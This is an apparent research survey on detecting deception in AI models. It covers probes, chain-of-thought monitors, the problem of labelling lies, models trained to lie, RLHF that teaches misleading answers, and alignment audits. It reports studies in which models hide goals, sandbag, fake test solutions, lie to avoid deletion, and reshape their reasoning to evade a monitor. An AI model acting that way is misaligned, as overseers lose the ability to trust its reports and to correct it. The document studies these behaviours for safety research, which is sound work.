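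A model's written reasoning may be incomplete for several reasons. The model may not write down what influenced it, as in the earlier experiments where a hint changed its answer without appearing in the reasoning. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Cundy and Gleave describe a study in which researchers penalised reasoning that revealed plans to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of leading models have repeatedly put training pressure on the reasoning by accident, and that models can do more and more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

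An admission of lying in an AI's reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose the reasoning never wrongly suggests a lie. If it reveals nine lies in ten, then finding no sign of a lie cuts the odds that the answer is a lie to a tenth of what they were. If it reveals only two in ten, the odds fall only to eight tenths of what they were. The overseer can't tell which rate is closer to the truth from reasoning that shows no sign of a lie.

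Experiments can easily overestimate how much reasoning reveals, because researchers often use the reasoning itself to establish that a model was lying. AISI's judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on models trained to lie, on which probes did much worse. But the researchers had removed from the test any examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the model's hidden belief, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the judge's success.

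### What access to internals adds

Goyal and colleagues tested how much lie detectors gain from seeing more than a model's reply. They trained small detectors on data from Liars' Bench, giving some only the reply and others its word probabilities or the model's activations as well. A single layer of activations provided most of the benefit, and further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that were missing from the training data.

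This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a small detector that reads only the reply is much weaker than a capable language model reading the same text. In the lie-detection contest, EleutherAI's best method without access to internals reached an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.945 for its best method with access. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer detected its lies well. The main advantage of probes in that study was that they were fast and used little compute.

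A high score doesn't show that a probe has detected what the model believes. In *AgentDecept*, Google's Gemini produced the behaviour, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Those activations can't contain Gemini's beliefs, so the probe must have detected signs of deception in the transcripts, which a good reader might also have found.

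*Telling FIBS* provides a better test. Hollinsworth and colleagues built larger probes, which combine information from several layers and many tokens, and trained them on 163,016 transcripts containing many kinds of falsehood. They first tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The probes' AUROCs on two benchmarks were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gains were small, but the probes cost far less to run. The researchers excluded some leading commercial models as monitors from the main comparison on one benchmark because those models blocked too many requests.

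The researchers then compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and the denials were identical, so someone reading them could only guess which was the lie. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%. This is the strongest evidence here that activations can reveal a lie that the text doesn't. But the researchers knew about the goal because it had been trained into the model, and strategic deception by a capable model could look different internally. Also, if one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct at these rates.

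Like a polygraph, a probe measures something that tends to accompany lying, and it needs a threshold tested on cases with known answers. The obedience test exposed a problem similar to the one that nervous innocent suspects pose for polygraphs.

However, an overseer has more control over the examination than a polygraph examiner does. It can fit a probe to a particular model using thousands of labelled answers. It can also write the model's replies. *Telling FIBS* did this by asking the model after an action whether, for example, it had done anything the user hadn't requested, then entering "Yes" and "No" in turn and comparing the probe's scores. The comparison cancels out any tendency of the probe to score everything in a certain context as suspicious.

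A developer can train a model on a probe's outputs, which creates a risk that the polygraph doesn't have, since an examiner can't use failed tests to reshape a suspect's mind. Cundy and Gleave's results show that this training can teach the model to evade a detector that previously worked. An overseer who wants to rely on a probe after training would be safer not using it during training.

The probes also help show how much an evaluator's intelligence matters. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations and has no understanding of the conversation, yet it detected many prompted lies that GPT-5.5 Pro missed when it had no reasoning to read. This supports Claim 4, if an instrument's readings count as evidence. But because they are so simple, the probes could not distinguish a lie from a broken formatting rule, which an intelligent reader probably could.

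## Experiments on trained and unintended deception

In human lie-detection studies, the researcher arranges who will lie, so there is little doubt that a liar knows the truth and wants the judge to believe something else. But an AI system that gives a false answer may not know it is false, or may not be trying to make anyone believe it. Researchers can't measure how well a lie detector works unless they can tell which of a model's false statements are lies.

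### Reflex or strategy

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), regard this labelling problem as the main obstacle to research on detecting AI deception. They adapt a scale from the study of animals that ranks deception by how much it depends on the other party's beliefs.

- Passive deception needs no action. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever it does, and it can't stop misleading predators.
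- Conditioned deception is an inborn or learned response to a situation. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door.
- Tactical deception depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to think. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe in a strong hand, and would play differently against an opponent with different beliefs.

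Smith and colleagues accept that the lower levels of deception can do serious harm, but they think developers can deal with them by measuring the behaviour and changing the training. An AI system that deceived strategically could try to defeat those measurements if it knew about them.

One can tell a habit from a tactic by changing what the target of the deception believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit. Such tests are easy to run on AI because situations can be replayed, but often nobody has run them, so the answer is unknown.

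Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which led to the rewarded decisions without a penalty from the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the reason, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation. Until then, it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag these summaries.

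### Role-play

Many experiments get a model to lie by assigning it a role. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but surrounded the answer with narration about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would score this as a lie. However, an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience, and the narration suggests that Gemini was writing fiction.

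Smith and colleagues showed several Google models instructions from MASK and instructions written by real developers, and asked whether the models would be likely to encounter them in real use. Every model except Gemma judged most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than the real instructions, and larger, newer models generally judged them the least plausible. Because the question might arouse suspicion, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the likely author's job for each set of instructions. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK instructions, but rarely for the real ones. It is still unclear whether models doubt the scenarios when nobody asks about them.

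Experiments on people face a similar objection, that the liars have little at stake. But a student with nothing to lose still tells a lie that the judge is meant to believe, so the statement is correctly labelled a lie even if the student is unusually relaxed. If a model takes the scenario for fiction, that label may be wrong. This could also affect comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power scored lower for honesty on MASK. If those models more readily recognise a scenario as fiction and play along, some of their apparent dishonesty may be role-play.

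MASK can also miss lies, because it checks only one statement in each answer. In one scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation and a visitor asks about it. The model admitted that the staff knew, but made up claims that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was dealing with them. MASK counted the answer as honest because it checked only the statement about the staff's knowledge. Missing such lies matters more when testing detectors on individual answers than when comparing models' overall honesty, which the benchmark was originally designed to do.

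### Prompts that change beliefs

MASK assumes that a model under pressure still believes the answers it gave to neutral questions. This assumption is safe for a human sender, since being asked to lie about a film doesn't change anyone's memory of it. It is less safe for a model, whose beliefs depend much more on the text in its context.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model. When they then said that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, Gemini usually still claimed to be Qwen. The same request almost always made it drop the characters in MASK. Gemini gave up the claim to be Qwen only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training. The researchers conclude that the instruction had changed Gemini's belief about itself,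 in which case its false claim was an honest mistake.

Gemini might instead have been obeying its instructions without believing them. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because Gemini readily returned to its own identity when the instructions told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because permission to stop role-playing clearly applies to a declared pretence, but a model told only "you are Qwen" may not think the permission applies to its own case.

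Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they know roughly what it wants. A dog that searches under the table presumably wants food and believes there is some there. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, the model's statements are also its only actions, so there may be nothing to show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

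### Possible ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think all five are worth pursuing but that none is sufficient.

- Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false and ignore its intentions. This covers more than deception and makes examples easier to produce. But they would still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether lines in a role-play count as false statements.
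- They could take their labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to deceive, there is little doubt, and Smith and colleagues consider the method sound for current models. But it labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector that only recognised written plans would get a perfect score, and future models may be able to deceive without writing a plan.
- They could train a known belief or lie into a model. Ordinary training of this kind shapes what a model does, so it may produce only a reflex. Training on documents that describe a fictional world can implant a belief, but it sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. Researchers therefore still have to check what the model believes, and this is harder if they have also trained it to hide the belief.
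- They could study deception in real use, where an AI agent's actions may contradict its statements. Real cases have more competing explanations, though, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
- They could develop detectors on simple deception and hope that these also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. Their objection is that nobody could confirm it without clear examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want confirmation before doing something as costly as withdrawing a model.

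One suggestion for future work is to test a lie detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players would play a game that rewards lying, and only one would have access to the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. But the detector might only have learned something about the game, such as which role a player has, since some roles give more reason to lie.

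Correct labels would not guarantee a working detector either. A probe can recognise new lies only if they share some internal feature with the lies it was trained on. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may find each attack by searching through possible moves, without any component that represents attacks of that kind. If a model's deceptions arose in a similar way, a probe trained on some of them might miss the rest.

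### Models trained to lie

The AISI study *Did You Lie?* tried to train models to lie while gathering better evidence of what those models believed. Cooney, Africa and Irving first reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. They concluded that none came with strong enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lying. For several, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. For example, a model that solves problems badly unless it sees a password may have learned to give bad answers without any sense of hiding its ability.

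Many of these models were also based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself were unreliable. Before any special training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours it did not have, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. When a model makes false confessions this often, its confessions are weak evidence of what it believes.

For prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under neutral instructions. They then asked each question again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and with one of 64 that led the model to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the prompts for lying also told the model to stand by its answer if challenged. The four detectors were the standard probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a probe that read the model's activations as it answered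 the question "did you lie?", the method of asking unrelated questions, and a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the chain of thought. Across 31 models, all four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

The trained lies came from seven hidden behaviours. Two models believed that every user was female, or that every user was male, and denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately got maths questions wrong if they were in English. The other four invented citations about AI safety, praised the work of apparent Anthropic researchers uncritically, promoted themselves over rival models, or dodged requests that might increase animal suffering. AISI trained each behaviour into two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 models. The training went as follows:

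1. Write instructions that describe the hidden behaviour. They tell the model to reason openly about it but to deny it when a user asks.
2. Have an AI model write about 2,000 questions, some of which should trigger the behaviour and some of which shouldn't, and mix in ordinary trivia.
3. Record the original model's reasoning and answers under these instructions, and have another AI model make small corrections.
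4. Remove the instructions and train the model on the corrected transcripts, so that it behaves this way by itself.

Some test questions asked about a behaviour the model had, and others about something it did not have. A model that secretly assumed the user was female might be asked whether it knew the user's gender and whether it knew their hair colour. It would answer no to both, but only the first answer would be a lie.

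The researchers checked the models' beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any answer whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the reasoning as well, so a model might only be repeating what it had learned to write. So they also set tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of such tasks for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, some of them disguised as puzzles. Many of the tasks also had acceptable answers that did not depend on the belief, so perfect scores were not expected. The second check covered only the gender and maths models. For the other seven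 of the 13 models, the evidence of belief comes mainly from their reasoning.

The table gives the median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
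| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paper attributes the figures for prompted lies to the same two Qwen models, but its separate results for those models average about 0.90 for each probe. The probes may therefore have lost more accuracy than the table suggests.

The standard probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its classifications were barely better than guessing, partly because of the threshold. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, which evidently worked badly for separating these lies from honest answers. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. But an overseer would need confirmed lies of the same kind to find that threshold.

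AISI also told an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the gender models, to test whether training itself made the lies harder to detect. The standard probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance on these prompted lies either, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for it to detect. Success on prompted lies is therefore poor evidence that a detector will work on trained ones.

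The judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but the way the researchers verified beliefs gave it an advantage. If the reasoning reveals half of a model's lies, and a judge catches 90% of those and none of the others, it catches 45% of all lies. If the researchers discard every lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal, the same judge would appear to catch 90%. AISI had also trained the models to reason openly about what they were hiding, which a strategic deceiver would have good reason to avoid. Even with these advantages, the judge scored lower than the 0.95 and 0.97 it reached on the two base models' prompted lies.

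Every way of verifying beliefs has a version of this flaw. To show that a statement is a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, and any method that shows this has already detected the lie. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. Field studies of the polygraph have the same flaw when they count only suspects who confessed. Checking beliefs in a different setting from the lie, as with the French translation, reduces the problem because the detector doesn't see the evidence the researchers used. It can't help with a model that hides its belief in every setting.

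Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that current lie detection methods could serve as an imperfect aid in a wider investigation. They think the methods are far from supporting claims such as a less than 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. The 13 models may also have been easier to catch than real deceivers would be, because AISI didn't train them to evade the detectors and because they learned to lie by imitating prompted behaviour. A model that learned to lie in some other way might look quite different internally.

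### Deception that nobody intended

Developers can also produce misleading models by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's ratings of answers, then train the main model to get high predicted ratings. This can reward answers that only look right, as well as undetected lies.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it separately on ratings of similar arguments and on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. The other model wrote programs and earned a reward when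 they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, these evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the results.

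| Training | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results, puts the change at −1.8 for the model trained on general preferences. For the model trained on ratings of similar arguments, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than chance. They weren't being careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passages before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

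The trained models became better at making wrong answers convincing. Before the training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect.

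Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. An improved version of the probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs. They conclude that detectors built for intended deception may not work on unintended deception. The RLHF model may also not have represented its programs as wrong, in which case its activations contained no sign of a lie for the probe to detect.

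In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their own evidence as partial, but think the bugs alone put the conclusions in doubt. If they are right, the study still shows that people approved many wrong answers from these particular models, but it is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models.

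Later results are mixed. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six publicly available models, some trained only to imitate good answers and some also trained on preferences. The models also trained on preferences faked compliance with requests slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few models, the comparison would have missed all but a very large effect. Faking compliance also differs from arguing persuasively for a wrong answer.

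In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o made it extremely prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the episode as an example of what can go wrong when developers optimise too hard for approval. Developers who check a few answers by hand can spot such flattery fairly easily, but they may overlook an error in a long program or a slightly wrong reading of a passage.

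### What this adds to Claim 1

According to Claim 1, a deceiver need not be more intelligent than the evaluator. The models that Wen and colleagues trained were weak even by the standards of 2024, and were clearly no more intelligent than the teachers and editors who approved most of their wrong answers. The bugs matter less here than for claims about ordinary RLHF, because some cases in which a less capable system misleads people are enough to support Claim 1.

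The evaluators, though, had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at normal speed. Panels of readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model can mislead capable people who can't check its work properly, and an overseer who has to review thousands of answers a day is in the same position.

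During training, the model produced a great many answers, and whatever earned approval was reinforced. The model adapted to human weaknesses without necessarily understanding them, much as weeds came to resemble crops without understanding farmers. A human liar gets far fewer attempts and usually learns little about why they failed. The model's intelligence may therefore not be the right thing to compare with the evaluator's. The danger from unintended deception depends both on how capable a model is and on how much training has rewarded it for satisfying a particular kind of evaluator.

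This supports Claim 1 for passive and conditioned deception. Tactical deception takes more ability, because the deceiver must work out what the evaluator believes and adjust to it. People of ordinary intelligence deceive one another this way, so it doesn't require superior intelligence in general. But researchers have confirmed few, if any, cases of AI systems doing it on their own initiative, so these experiments can't show how capable a model would need to be to deceive a careful overseer this way.

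## Experiments that vary the evaluator's capability and access

According to Claim 2, more intelligent evaluators detect little more than less intelligent ones with the same information. The human evidence for this comes from judges whose real accuracy has an estimated standard deviation of only 0.80 percentage points. AI evaluators vary far more. Some small language models can hardly tell lies from honest statements, while the AI monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) flagged 89% of the answers from other models that most human annotators considered deceptive, and the annotators agreed with 94% of its flags. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody had established which answers really were deceptive.

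A strong relationship can look weak in a group whose members are all alike, a problem that statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of ρ with detection ability across evaluators of every kind, and people cover only a fraction *u* of the full spread in intelligence. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among people alone is

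r = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

With ρ = 0.7 and *u* = 0.1, this comes to about 0.10, which a study of a few hundred people could easily miss.

The formula shows only that the human result is compatible with a strong effect over a wider range, and the human data give some reason to doubt that the effect is strong. Even if intelligence explained all the real differences between judges, an evaluator would have to be 20 standard deviations above the human average to reach 70% accuracy, assuming the linear trend continued that far. Nobody knows whether it does, and finding out requires testing evaluators outside the human range.

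### Asking models whether they lied

The August 2026 study by Hopkins and colleagues, published by Anthropic, compared AI evaluators of very different sizes. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of openly available models in 12 settings. Like Ren and colleagues, they looked for answers under pressure that contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. They also asked "Are you sure?" to see whether the model stood by its answer, and used GPT-5, which had the correct answers, to remove borderline cases.

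In one setting, a model representing a celebrity family denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally. In another, a model is told that its developers will delete it if its chess rating exceeds 1,200, and it picks the wrong move in an easy puzzle. In a third, the model sees examples in which a star marks the correct option, then chooses a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. Settings that gave models a reason to hide their abilities produced lies more than 76% of the time in every model, while those that encouraged them to agree with a user stayed below about 32%.

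The researchers then asked the models whether the assistant in the transcript had lied. They also fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on about 5,000 examples at a time, half lies and half truths, and tested them on types of lie left out of the training.

| Evaluator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Smaller models, simply asked | Near 0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, simply asked | 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the lie and the question |
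| Qwen3-235B, simply asked | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-3, familiar types of lie | 0.95, up from 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-3, new types of lie | 0.70 to 0.75 |

Larger models with no special training often beat the fine-tuned detectors on new types of lie. General capability helped more here than practice, which resembles the finding that years of experience did not help the police officers. More practice would probably not have closed the gap, because most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on several types of lie did not make the detectors more general.

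The fine-tuned detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Training on false denials of one ability helped with the chess lies, which also involve pretending to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues add that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. In the star setting, one process may choose the starred option while another makes up a plausible explanation. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and training it to confess can't give it the missing knowledge. This would fit their finding that models did better when the speaker was presented as another AI than when they were asked "Did you lie?", although a model in a role may also be reluctant to break character.

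### What the high scores measure

The comparison that showed a rise from near chance to 0.98 changed the liar along with the evaluator, so it doesn't refute Claim 2 as clearly as it first seems to. The researchers were testing whether models would admit to their lies, so each model appears to have judged its own statements. Larger models might tell lies that are easier to recognise, and UK AISI found that detectors tended to do better on prompted lies by more capable models. Qwen and Gemma also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

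An evaluator could also have detected the lies from cues in the transcripts, without considering whether the answer was false, much as von Klinski and colleagues' earlier probes reacted to the instructions. In the chess example, only the dishonest version contains the threat of deletion. In the multiple-choice questions, only the dishonest version has a star, or a user who wants to break into his boss's email. One setting explicitly told the model to lie, and Hopkins and colleagues call such cases trivial for a monitor with full information. One of their four ways of asking left out the system instructions, which removes the chess threat, but it still showed the user's messages.

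A test of Claim 2 requires all the evaluators to have the same information. These evaluators did not, because larger models also know more, for example about the celebrity's conviction. A fairer experiment would show every evaluator the same transcripts, written by one model, and tell all of them the correct answers.

Another problem is the labels. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of them, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour statements presented as their own. The study's agreement rates imply that GPT-5 matched a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples, or about 82%. If the disagreements were spread evenly across lies and truths, an evaluator that gave the same verdicts as the annotator would have an AUROC of only about 0.82 against GPT-5's labels. Qwen's score of 0.98 or more may therefore partly reflect agreement with GPT-5 about what counts as a lie. The 0.82 estimate is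 rough because it relies on only 65 examples and one annotator, who could be wrong.

Noisy labels can't explain the whole difference between the models, since an evaluator that only guesses will score near 0.5 however good the labels are. The larger model was probably better at using the information in the transcripts. It is unclear how much of its advantage came from better reasoning, and how much from knowledge or from lies that were easier to detect.

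### AI judges of human lies

More capable evaluators have shown much less of an advantage when people do the lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. A Michigan State University account, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), mentions more than 19,000 AI participants, but all of them were the same model playing different characters, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, and the character made no meaningful difference. The large number therefore makes the results precise for Gemini but doesn't make them representative of AI evaluators.

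Gemini did best on people's statements about their friends, with an accuracy of 57.7%. It tended to believe those statements, but when it watched interviews about cheating, it judged that more than three quarters of the interviewees had cheated and were lying about it. The study's preprint reports that Gemini fell below chance on interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time. When the researchers made lies as rare as they are in ordinary life, its accuracy dropped to 15.9%. A suspicious judge would be expected to show such a drop. If a judge believes only one true statement in five, its accuracy approaches 20% as lies become rare, however many lies it catches.

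Gemini 1.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about the strongest evaluators. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 700 statements, which makes it a cleaner test of Claim 2 than an experiment where the lies change with the evaluator. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating.

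Over 39,200 judgements, the four models averaged 54.6% accuracy, almost exactly the human figure. Claude was significantly more accurate than the other three, while GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 did not differ significantly. Given that average, Claude's accuracy was at most about 68% if the other three together did no worse than guessing. Claude also judged more statements truthful than the others did.

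Each model received the principles of one of seven theories of deception and, in half the judgements, also passages from the theory's literature. The passages made no difference to accuracy (54.5% with them, 54.6% without). Across the theories, accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements the models believed ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Models believed the most statements when given Levine's own theory, which holds that people believe others by default. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked informative evidence, but did not give them more evidence.

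*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of written deception, compared models on seven datasets and found that larger ones, including GPT-4o, were less sensitive to the wording of the prompt but not notably more accurate.

Poor cues could explain most of this. On Hartwig and Bond's figures, even an ideal user of the known cues would be right only about 65% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. Qwen could not reach its 0.98 on such material, however intelligent it was. Its transcripts must have contained far more information. They included the pressure to lie and often concerned well-known facts, which can be looked up, unlike whether a student really likes a friend.

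But poor cues can't explain the results for the cheating interviews. People do well on some of these, so they must contain useful information. In the 2026 study, the models' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. With one theory and its supporting passages, the models were right only 28.8% of the time on one set of interviews. Reversing every verdict would have raised this to 71.2%. If half the interviewees were lying, as the researchers intended, the models had picked up something that distinguished liars from honest students but interpreted it backwards.

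These results support Claim 2 for brief statements that the evaluator can't check. When the material is more informative, evaluators differ considerably in how they use it, but these studies don't show that intelligence explains the differences. An overseer who tested an AI evaluator only on people's opinions about their friends would not have discovered that it treats most honest people as guilty in an interrogation.

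### Skill and access in blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators look for a hidden fault in a model without being told what it is. Their success depends on both their skill and what they can examine. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its developer scored answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different access then investigated the model, and three found the objective. The teams also had different members, so their results can't show which difference mattered.

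An AI investigator makes the comparison easier, because researchers can run the same investigator with different tools and with no memory of earlier attempts. Bricken, Wang and colleagues repeated the Marks audit this way in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). They report that tools for interpreting the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were key to winning. The search tool gives the investigator a source other than the suspect, much like the physical evidence and third-party information through which people usually discover lies.

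Sheshadri and colleagues used a larger set of 56 models. They combined 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, with two ways of teaching a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as successful if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

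| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Added vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Added reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Added tool for making the model continue plain text | About 35% |
| The same tool, with another AI writing varied inputs for it | 58.0% |

With the investigator's capability fixed, its success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0% depending on its tools. This is strong evidence that tools matter, but more access did not always help. The vector made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. The investigator could also make the model continue plain text, which may reveal what the model hides in conversation, but in two thirds of its attempts it never did so. This tool became useful once another AI supplied the inputs, so part of the gain came from skill built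 into the tool.

AuditBench found that investigators could also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing programs that stored the expected test answers. A tool that translates activations into readable features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it, so intelligence may matter more in an open investigation than in a laboratory study where judges only have to answer "lie" or "truth". AuditBench can't confirm this because it did not vary the investigator's capability, though it raises the possibility that the difficulty will shrink as investigators improve.

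The model's training affected the investigator's success almost as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Tools that read activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models but tended to lower it on models with the stronger training. Marks and colleagues introduced the method of teaching a behaviour through documents, which may partly explain why reading internals looked so useful in their earlier audit.

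Human investigators struggled in a harder game from late 2025, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Researchers split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which investigated them. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could, unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits or other features that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning.

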